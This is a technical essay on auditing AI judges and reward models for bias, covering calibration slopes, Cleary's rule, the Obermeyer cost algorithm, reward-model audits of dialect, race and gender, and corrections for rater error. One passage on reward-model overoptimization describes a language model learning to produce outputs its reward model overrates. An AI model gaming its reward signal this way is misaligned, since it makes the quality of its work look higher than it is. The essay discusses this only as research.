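Overfitting is a common cause of slopes below one. A model with many predictors and few patients picks up chance patterns that don't recur in new patients, so part of the spread in its predictions is noise. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models on patients in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37. With a slope of 0.37 and α at 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 69%. The researchers consider the slopes consistent with overfitting.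 But the slope also depends on the patients. For the model with the best average slope, the slope expected in a new country ranged from 0.45 to 1.25.

Stevens and Poppe (2018) argue in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* that the name "calibration slope" overstates what the statistic measures. Of 40 papers that used it, 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. A model that doubled every patient's odds would report a 20% risk as 33% and a 50% risk as 67%, but its slope would still be one and the error would appear only in α.

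Like any single line fitted to everyone, this one can't reveal whether the score favours a group. A model with a slope of 0.5 exaggerates everyone's risk by the same rule, and halving the predicted log-odds corrects it for everyone if α is 0. The exaggeration can still do more harm to a group with many high predictions, for example by sending more of its members for unnecessary treatment. An auditor has to compare lines fitted to each group separately to find out whether the score treats them differently.

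### Cleary's rule for test bias

Psychologists have compared groups this way since the 1960s. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a subgroup if it makes consistent errors in predicting that subgroup's outcomes. An unbiased test therefore needs only one regression line for all groups. Cleary applied the rule to the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) and the grades of Black and White students at three integrated colleges. The groups' regression lines did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges. At the third, a common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

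Later studies of hiring and admissions tests have mostly found the same kind of error. The groups' regression lines have similar slopes, but a common line overpredicts the performance of the lower-scoring minority group. By Cleary's rule, such a test is biased in that group's favour.

An unreliable test will produce this result even if it favours neither group. With the fair judge in the running example, the two groups' lines are 3.3 points apart. If the groups are the same size, a common line overpredicts the weaker group's quality by 1.4 points on average and underpredicts the stronger group's by the same amount.

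The share of the published overprediction that unreliability explains depends on how reliable the test is. The distance between the lines is (1 − reliability) × true gap, so at a reliability of 0.9 the lines are a tenth of the true gap apart. Unreliability therefore can't explain a large overprediction by a highly reliable test.

Differences in circumstances could explain some of the rest. If students from one group more often have to work while studying, they may get lower grades than other students with the same test score, even if the test measured their preparation correctly. The outcome may also be unfair. If supervisors underrate minority employees, a fair hiring test would seem to overpredict those employees' performance. Similar slopes are weak evidence of equal treatment if the minority sample is too small to reveal a difference.

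A score can also pass Cleary's rule and still have favouritism, as scores shrunk towards group averages do in Kelley's paradox.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

The best-known audit of this kind concerns a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, input data and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for a care management programme. The algorithm didn't use race as an input.

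At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

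Regression to the mean could produce some of this gap, because Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.90 conditions compared with 1.20. At equal scores, a noisy but fair score would leave a gap of (1 − reliability) × 0.70 conditions between the groups. Even a score that was pure noise would leave a gap of only 0.70, less than the observed gap of 1.0.

That calculation assumes that the gap stays constant as patients get sicker, but gaps between counts often grow as the counts do. Black patients had 58% more conditions overall and 26% more at the cut-off. If the formula holds for the logarithm of the number of conditions, a fair score with a reliability of about one-half would produce the 26% gap at the cut-off. The difference in illness at equal scores therefore doesn't prove that the score was unfair.

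The stronger evidence comes from costs. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical spending in the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year.

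Noise in the count of conditions can't explain the $1,801 difference, because it would push the difference the other way. Black patients were sicker on average, so at the same recorded count they would tend to be truly sicker than White patients and should have cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to differences in how patients and doctors interact. A score that accurately forecasts spending will reflect the effects of both.

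Retraining supports this explanation. The researchers built new models from the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the outcome that each model predicted:

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% |
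| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% |

The developer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Predicting an index of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

If the new score measured illness as noisily as the old one, regression to the mean could explain no more than the remaining 16% of the gap. The new score was probably less noisy, because its developers trained it partly on health, so regression's share may be somewhat larger. Most of the gap came from the choice of outcome. Whether to call it favouritism depends on what the score should measure. The old score treated equally expensive patients alike, but favoured White patients among those who were equally ill. The programme was for patients with complex health needs.

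### Why a reward model's scale is arbitrary

Reward models learn from choices instead of outcomes. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most reward models then use the Bradley–Terry model, in which

log-odds of choosing A over B = reward of A − reward of B

An answer whose reward is 2.20 higher should therefore win 90% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward leaves them unchanged, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes.

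Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so training would also allow a different constant to be added to the rewards for each prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that rewards under different prompts need not share a common scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about whole domains. If annotators compare code only with other code, the data don't determine whether a program should get a higher reward than a poem.

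Suppose a reward model assigns rewards of 1 and 3 to two answers to one prompt, and 11 and 13 to two answers to another. Human raters give the first pair 4 and 5 out of 5, and the second pair 2 and 3. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but regressing its rewards on the human scores gives a slope of −3.6. Subtracting 10 from both rewards under the second prompt changes the slope to 0.4 without changing which answer the model predicts raters will choose for each prompt.

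Even within one prompt, a slope of one between rewards and human scores has no special meaning, because rewards are in log-odds and human scores are in points. A better check is to use the difference between two answers' rewards as the predicted log-odds that a person will prefer the first, and to fit a logistic regression of new human choices on that difference. A calibration slope below one means the model is too confident about which answer people will prefer.

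An earlier audit shows how the arbitrary scale can mislead. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested eight reward models on the abstracts of scientific papers. They treated the authors' disciplines as eight social groups and compared average rewards across 2,000 abstracts from each. The averages differed significantly between disciplines for all eight models. But each abstract responded to a prompt naming a different paper, and Song and colleagues assumed that the abstracts were equally good because experts had written them. Either different prompt constants or real differences in quality could explain the result.

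Song and colleagues measured unfairness as the largest difference between two disciplines' average rewards, divided by the model's overall average reward. The results ranged from 9.78% to 262.89%, except for one model at −111.52%. Dividing by the average makes the measure depend on the arbitrary constant in the model's rewards. If two groups average 1 and 3, the measure is 100%, but adding 10 to every reward lowers it to 17%. Song and colleagues concluded that the best reward models were also fairer, partly because Nemotron-4-340B scored only 12.49%. But Nemotron had the second-highest ratio of variation between disciplines to variation within them among the eight models, and the constant doesn't affect that ratio.

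### How mislabelled choices flatten rewards

Annotators sometimes record the wrong choice, by misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. Suppose this happens in a fraction ε of comparisons, whichever answer is better. The formula in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) then becomes

recorded preference = (1 − ε) × true preference + ε × (1 − true preference)

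If annotators truly prefer an answer 90% of the time but 20% of labels are flipped, the recorded preference is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a reward difference of 1.05 instead of 2.20. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

| True preference | Recorded preference | True log-odds | Learned log-odds | Share kept |
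|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

The flattening is greatest for the clearest preferences, because no recorded preference can exceed 80%. It compresses the differences between answers without favouring any author, because the flips don't depend on who wrote an answer and the recorded preference still rises with the true one. However, if an auditor plotted the learned differences against the true ones, the model would appear to underrate excellent answers.

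It also can't be found by checking the model against more labels of the same kind. The model predicts 74%, and the annotators' recorded choices agree 74% of the time, so the calibration slope is one. Checking individual labels doesn't help much either. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove that when a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knows the true preference is 90% will be wrong at least 10% of the time about whether a single label was flipped. For a 60% preference, they will be wrong at least 40% of the time.

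Flips can affect groups unequally if annotators misread one dialect more often. If the flip rate is 10% for one dialect and 30% for another, a true preference of 90% is recorded as 82% in the first and 66% in the second. The reward model would then separate good answers from bad ones less well in the second dialect, but this alone wouldn't make it give lower scores to every answer in that dialect.

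Errors that all go in the same direction are more serious. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who fall back on a default, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats, when they don't read closely. A Bradley–Terry model can represent such a default, so it fits the data while ranking some pairs in the wrong order. If the default were a preference for standard English, the model would show real favouritism towards it.

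### Audits of dialect, race and gender

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A rule-based system translated the texts from mainstream American English into African American Language. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was significant for 12 models.

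Noisier labels for African American Language or a shortage of training examples could produce that drop, but they are a less natural explanation for the second result. When Mire and colleagues compared an answer with its translation under the same prompt, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, even when the prompt was in African American Language. The arbitrary constants cancel because the prompt is the same, and the two answers were meant to have the same content.

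The models may have penalized awkward writing in the translations. People who checked one part of the translation system rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which people wrote both versions, six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American version and two favoured neither. This test isn't conclusive either, because the texts were mostly social media posts, which the models scored without a prompt. Still, the evidence for a general penalty is much weaker than the translated pairs suggest.

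A newer audit, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found less consistent effects. It gave ten reward models the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in standard or African American English. Eight models had a significant difference in average reward, but the direction changed with the task. The pooled difference favoured standard English by 0.43 on algorithm problems and African American English by 0.14 on planning problems, and all the effects were small.

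Here the dialect was in the prompt, not in the answer. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine how rewards under two different prompts should compare, so reward differences with no consistent sign could be arbitrary constants. These differences matter if a developer compares rewards across prompts, for instance by keeping only training examples above a certain reward, but they don't affect a method that compares answers to one prompt.

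Demir and colleagues separated these two effects. They used a reward model from the Skywork family to score the same responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as Black or white, or female or male. Scores were about 0.24 higher on average under the white or male prompt. This constant cancels out in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

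The remaining effect is a bonus for matching the prompt. Responses written for the white prompt scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the Black prompt, while responses written for the Black prompt gained only 0.153 from the same change. Half the difference, about 0.09, is the bonus for tailoring the answer to the person's race. The bonus for gender was 0.15. If two answers were otherwise equally good, the tailored one would win about 52% of comparisons for race and 54% for gender, instead of 50%. This is small, but training repeats the comparison many times. Demir and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning improved responses overall but increased the differences in quality between demographic versions of a prompt.

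As in the label experiments, neither noise nor a quality gap can create this bonus, and random label flips would shrink it. Race and gender were irrelevant to the task in these prompts, so the bonus is a real defect. However, it rewards different treatment and doesn't consistently favour one group.

Other designs put the group label in the response. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) adds "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to otherwise identical responses. Both responses answer the same prompt, so their rewards are on the same scale. Images are harder to match this exactly. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that image reward models' scores varied with race and gender even in closely matched pictures, but some of those pictures also differed in earrings, facial hair or background.

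### Why selected outputs score lower on a second measure

Developers often generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. That answer is usually better than average, but the reward model also tends to overrate it. Any second measure with independent errors will score it lower.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the size of the effect. When scores follow a bell curve and the errors are independent,

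expected overstatement = (1 − reliability) × spread of the scores × κ

where κ is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average. It is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The original judge in the running example has a reliability of two-thirds and a spread of 12.2 points, so its favourites would get these averages:

| Answers generated | Judge's score for its favourite | Human mark for the same answer | Difference |
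|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 73.4 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 7.2 |

This can look like favouritism. Suppose a chatbot shows users whichever of sixteen drafts the judge scores highest, and an auditor compares these answers with unselected answers written by people. On average, the judge scores the chatbot's answers 7.2 points higher than human raters do, but gives the people's answers the same score as the raters. The auditor would conclude that the judge favours the chatbot, even though authorship doesn't affect its scores.

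To check whether selecting the winning drafts caused the difference, the auditor can have the judge score drafts picked at random. If it did, the difference will disappear. Scoring the same winning drafts again may not be enough, because the text itself causes some of the judge's errors, and those will recur.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on other questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Selecting a winner by reward inflates its score for the same statistical reason. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias in the measured gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

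*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) shows that if a reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the true quality of selected answers rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in reward. The fraction in the example is two-thirds. Under these assumptions, harder selection widens the gap between reward and true quality but still improves the answers, which helps distinguish regression to the mean from a worse problem.

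*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that true reward did not always rise with the reward model's score, which this kind of noise can't explain. A language model trained against a reward model can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Even randomly chosen drafts from that language model will then score too high. In that case, the reward model scores the language model's answers above equally good answers by others, even without information about who wrote them.

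## Repeated ratings and corrections for measurement error

With only one human mark per essay, an auditor can't tell how much of a low slope comes from error in the marks. A second mark makes this possible if its errors are independent of those in the first mark and in the judge's scores. The two human marks then covary only because both reflect the essay's true quality, so their covariance estimates the variance of true quality.

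### How a second rating separates noise from compression

Suppose a second human, as noisy as the first, marks every essay in the running example. Each human's marks have a variance of 1.5, and the two sets have a covariance of 1, so the reliability of each set is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. Dividing a judge's slope on the first human's marks by this reliability gives its slope on true quality. The slope rises from 0.67 to 1 for the original judge and from 0.44 to 0.67 for the shrunken judge.

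The auditor can also use the second mark as what economists call an instrument, a variable that is related to the true value of the predictor but not to the error in it:

corrected slope = covariance of judge's score and second mark ÷ covariance of the two marks

This gives 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for the original judge and 0.67 ÷ 1 = 0.67 for the shrunken one. The second rater can be harsher or noisier than the first, or use a different scale, because any stretching of the second mark multiplies both covariances equally. The auditor should also swap the two raters and repeat the calculation. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, either the raters spread their marks differently or the judge shares more errors with one of them.

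The correction makes the slope estimate somewhat less precise. With 400 essays, the original judge's corrected slope has a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the uncorrected slope.

The reliability has to come from essays as varied as those in the audit. In the earlier example with a narrower range of quality, the original judge's slope was 0.33. Dividing by a reliability of 0.67 taken from a more varied class gives 0.5, so the judge would wrongly seem to compress its scores. The human's error variance of 0.5 is safer to reuse because it doesn't depend on how much the essays differ.

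A corrected slope of 0.67 shows that the shrunken judge really compresses its scores, but it doesn't show that the compression is a mistake. Only the reverse regression can test whether the amount of shrinkage is right.

### Correcting the gap between groups

The same correction removes the false favouritism described by Goldberger's formula. The auditor estimates the corrected slope within groups and then calculates

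corrected group gap = gap in judge's average scores − corrected slope × gap in average human marks

The table applies this to the two groups of writers whose essays average 70 and 60. Gaps are in points.

| Judge's scores | Gap in judge's averages | Corrected slope | Uncorrected group coefficient | Corrected group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Shrunk towards 65 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 0 |
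| Shrunk towards group averages | 10 | 0.67 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

The corrected gaps match each judge's true favouritism. If the auditor calculated the covariances for both groups together, the last gap would be 2.7 instead of 3.3. If the slopes differ between groups, a single gap isn't enough, and the auditor has to compare the corrected lines at several levels of quality.

### Other corrections and how they fail

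Deming regression allows for error in both scores and needs no second mark, but the auditor has to know the ratio of the judge's error variance to the human's. With the correct ratio, it gives the right slope for both judges in the example. But if a developer reduces the original judge's error variance to 0.1 and the auditor still assumes that judge and human are equally noisy, the estimated slope is 0.82 instead of 1, and the more accurate judge appears to compress its scores.

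Having the judge score the same essays again doesn't solve this. A judge that always gives an essay the same score would seem to have no error, even if it misjudges the essay the same way every time. Deming regression gives the original judge a slope of 1.5 if the judge's error is assumed to be zero.

In simulation-extrapolation, the auditor adds random error to the human marks, records how far the slope falls, and extends the trend back to zero error variance. In the example, the slope is 0.67 with the original error variance of 0.5, 0.50 after adding another 0.5, and 0.40 after adding 1.0. The exact curve through these points reaches 1 at zero error variance, but a quadratic curve, a common choice, reaches only 0.90. The method therefore depends on choosing the right curve as well as knowing the original error variance.

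*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) applied this method to an AI judge's scores. GPT-5.4 rated 16,940 answers from 343 research interviews on seven qualities, such as clarity and relevance to the research question, and on how much each answer contributed to the study's published findings. The paper then tested which qualities predicted that contribution. Clarity did not predict it, but error in the clarity ratings might have hidden an effect.

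After simulation-extrapolation, clarity still had no significant effect, and the coefficient for relevance to the research question rose from 0.922 to 1.320. Some other coefficients fell, including the one for spontaneity (how much an answer adds beyond the question), which went from 0.093 to 0.002. Noise in one predictor can shift part of its effect onto a related predictor, just as noise in human marks shifts part of the effect of quality onto group membership.

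These corrected figures are still uncertain, because GPT-5.4 rated both the predictors and the outcome. Ivey and colleagues examined 40 cases where the model disagreed most with human annotators. In ten of them, the participant gave a short reply such as "mm-hmm", and the model rated these replies lower than people did on most qualities. An error that lowers several ratings of the same answer makes those ratings look related. Simulation-extrapolation can't correct for this, because it assumes the errors are independent.

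A simpler method uses Kelley's formula to replace each human mark with the best estimate of true quality, which turns classical error into Berkson error. This gives the same slope as dividing the uncorrected slope by the reliability. The method requires the correct reliability and, when the audit compares groups, the correct average for each group. The formula's straight-line assumption may also fail near the ends of a scale.

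Latent-variable rater models estimate the quality of the outputs and the habits of the raters together. In the many-facet Rasch model, for example,

log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a Bradley–Terry model to use both scores and choices between two answers. It adds terms for answer order, answer length, and whether the judge and the answering model came from the same company. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations judged by GPT-4, the same-company term was 0.411, which means a model from the judge's company would win 60% of comparisons with an equally able rival. The length term was 0.163, which means an answer one standard deviation longer would win 54%.

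These terms are reliable only if the statistical model's assumptions hold. If GPT-4 is the only judge, we can't tell from the data whether it overrates OpenAI's models or those models are better, since either would produce the same wins. Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for the same-company term. Their correction raised the estimates for models from the judge's company, although removing a bonus should by itself lower them. The length term has a similar weakness, because a model's longer answers may also be its better ones.

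The basic Rasch model also gives every rater the same slope, so it can't represent a judge that compresses its scores. Eckes and Jin had to add a term for each rater's tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. In all these models, quality is whatever the raters have in common. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), a rater model passed the usual convergence checks, but the six AI judges whose ratings it used gave high ratings to only 73.3% of answers known to be correct. With the answer key, they did so for 97.5%. An auditor should therefore include some outputs of known quality.

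### Comparing scores with estimated true scores

Essay-scoring researchers have a measure of accuracy that allows for error in human marks, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, define it as

PRMSE = 1 − average squared error against true scores ÷ variance of true scores

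A perfect grader gets 1 on this measure, and one that gives every essay the average score gets 0. Nobody observes the true scores, but two sets of human marks are enough to estimate the measure. The average squared difference between the judge's scores and the human marks includes the human's error variance, so the auditor subtracts it. If two human raters are equally severe and equally noisy, half the average squared difference between their marks estimates that variance.

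For the original judge in the running example, the squared difference from a human mark averages 1. Subtracting the human error variance of 0.5 leaves 0.5, so the judge's PRMSE is 0.5, the same as a single human rater's. For the shrunken judge, the squared difference averages 0.83, so the same subtraction leaves 0.33 and the PRMSE is 0.67. PRMSE therefore rises when a developer shrinks the judge's scores by the right amount, while the slope on the human marks falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

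Tian and colleagues used PRMSE to compare four models on answers from Massachusetts school tests. GPT-5 reached 0.946 in mathematics but only 0.231 for written expression in English, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with 0.694. The English results come from only 110 to 128 answers per model. PRMSE also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. The 332 mathematics answers came from 68 questions, most scored from 0 to 4. With about five answers per question, the sample seems to contain roughly one answer for each score. Such a sample varies more than the answers from an ordinary class. If the variance of true quality in the running example rose from 1 to 4, the original judge's PRMSE would rise from 0.5 to 0.875 even though its errors stayed the same.

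Common fairness measures for essay scoring don't allow for error in the human marks. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) used measures from earlier work, including Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019). The overall score difference is the share of variance in the gap between the two scores (machine minus human) that students' demographics explain. The conditional score difference is the extra share that demographics explain once the regression includes the human score. The conditional measure controls for a single noisy mark, so Goldberger's formula applies.

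The original judge in the running example favours neither group, but when two groups of equal size are ten points apart, it has an overall difference of 0 and a conditional difference of 0.024. With a gap of five points, the conditional difference is 0.007. When Yang and colleagues tested nine scoring models for bias by students' economic status, the significant conditional differences ranged from 0.005 to 0.028. Four of the models had significant conditional differences on three or four of the 12 essay questions and no significant overall difference on any of the 12.

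Noise in the human marks would produce that pattern, but so would real favouritism by a model that shrinks its scores towards group averages. A second human mark could separate the two explanations.

Measures borrowed from machine learning have the same problem. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) uses equalized odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, and treats the human score as the truth. Suppose an essay in the running example needs at least 80 for a distinction. Of the essays that get a distinction from the human, the original judge also gives one to 55% in the stronger group and 37% in the weaker group. If the auditor could use true quality instead of the human score, the rates would be 73% and 68%. The remaining gap exists because the stronger group's best essays are further above 80.

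### Correcting a pass/fail judge

A pass/fail judge's pass rate rises in a straight line with the true rate, so an auditor who knows its sensitivity and specificity can work backwards. Lee and colleagues give the formula:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To apply the correction, the auditor has humans label a sample of outputs, estimates the judge's error rates from that sample, and uses the judge alone on the rest. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a pass rate of 72% is corrected to (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 70%. The labelled sample doesn't need the same share of correct outputs as the rest, but the judge must have the same error rates on both. When an auditor compares two systems, estimating the error rates separately for each is safer.

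Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies sampling error. Lee and colleagues calculate that if this judge passes 30% of outputs, an auditor needs about 200 human labels to get a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many outputs the judge grades. Those labels may be more useful on their own. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, the corrected estimates from all seven judges tested were less precise than estimates from the human labels alone. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of 56 pairings of judge and graded model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on a benchmark with images.

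The method also works for rating scales. It uses a table that shows, for outputs that deserve a given score, how often the judge gives each possible score. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-point scale. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the judge gave that rating to about 312. The corrected estimate was about 265. The method corrects the overall distribution of scores but not the scores of individual papers.

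Mistakes in the human labels can make the correction overshoot. In the earlier example, annotators who were right 90% of the time lowered the judge's apparent sensitivity to 0.84 and its apparent specificity to 0.64. An auditor who used those figures would correct the observed pass rates of 72% and 66% to 75% and 62.5%. The true rates are 70% and 60%, a gap of 10 points, but the correction widens the observed gap from 6 points to 12.5.

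*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how to recover the judge's real error rates if the auditor knows how often the annotators make each kind of mistake. Estimating the annotators' error rates requires a set of adjudicated answers, or repeated labels with further assumptions. One noisy label per output is generally not enough. The calculation also requires the judge's mistakes to be independent of the annotators' mistakes, both among correct outputs and among incorrect ones.

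### When raters and judges share errors

The weakest assumption behind all these corrections is that errors are independent, since human raters and language models may share habits such as overrating long essays. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* warns that averaging several raters' scores doesn't remove a bias they share, and a second rating doesn't reveal it either.

Suppose half of each human's error variance in the running example comes from overrating long essays, and that this part is identical for both raters. Each mark then has a variance of 1.5 as before, but the two marks have a covariance of 1.25 instead of 1. Their apparent reliability is 0.83 instead of 0.67. Three judges that all have a slope of one on true quality would get different corrected slopes:

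| Judge's credit for length | Covariance with a human mark | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Same as the raters | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Twice the raters' | 1.50 | 1.20 |

The judge that ignores length appears to compress its scores, while the judge that copies the raters' mistake appears perfect.

The error can also reverse a finding of favouritism. Suppose two groups write equally good essays, but raters give one group three extra points on average because its essays are longer. A judge that ignores length gives both groups the same average, so its corrected gap is 0 − 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 points against the group with longer essays. A judge that shares the raters' bias has a corrected gap of 3 − 1 × 3, or zero, so the audit would wrongly identify only the first judge as biased.

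An auditor who suspects a feature, such as length, can add it to the regression. In this example, that removes the shared error, but it also removes any real quality that comes with length. For pass/fail judges, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers. This helps only if the human labels are right within each set. Answer keys and controlled experiments are stronger checks because they don't rely on the same raters.

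When no such check is possible, the auditor can still calculate how much shared error would explain the result. A corrected slope of 0.8 could come from a judge with a true slope of one if a fifth of the covariance between the human marks came from errors the raters share but the judge doesn't. A corrected slope of 0.4 would require three-fifths, which is much less plausible for trained raters with a detailed rubric.

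### An order for the audit

1. Decide whether the question is about severity, compression, calibration or favouritism, and whether the score is meant to reward work or to predict something. This determines which regression matters.

2. Collect a second human rating for a random sample of outputs from every group. The second rater shouldn't see the first rating or the judge's score. Include some outputs of known quality.

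3. Report the average and standard deviation of each set of scores, and the correlations between them, separately for each group. Check how many scores are at the ends of the scale.

4. Fit the regression in both directions. Use the reverse regression to check calibration, and don't interpret the direct slope yet.

5. Correct the direct slope with the second rating, then swap the two human raters and repeat. Use the corrected slope to calculate the group gap, and give confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the correction.

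6. Simulate a judge without favouritism. Draw true quality for each group, using the group's average human mark and the covariance of its two ratings. Add independent errors to create two human marks. Then create judge scores with the real judge's severity, compression and noise, but no credit for group membership. Round all the scores and cut them off at the ends of the scale, as in the real data. Run the whole analysis on at least a thousand simulated datasets and compare the real result with the simulated ones.

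In the running example, with the original judge and 200 essays from each group, about 95% of uncorrected group coefficients would fall between 1.4 and 5.3 points. An observed coefficient of 4 would therefore be no evidence of favouritism. The corrected gaps would centre on zero, with about 95% falling between −2.3 and 2.3 points.

7. Add a known amount of favouritism to the simulated judge, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their triage rankings, and check how often the audit detects it. In the same example, the audit would detect a three-point bonus a little less than three times in four, so a null result wouldn't rule one out.

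8. Repeat the simulation with an error that the human raters share, such as extra credit for length. If a plausible amount reproduces the real result, run an experiment that changes that feature alone before calling the judge biased.
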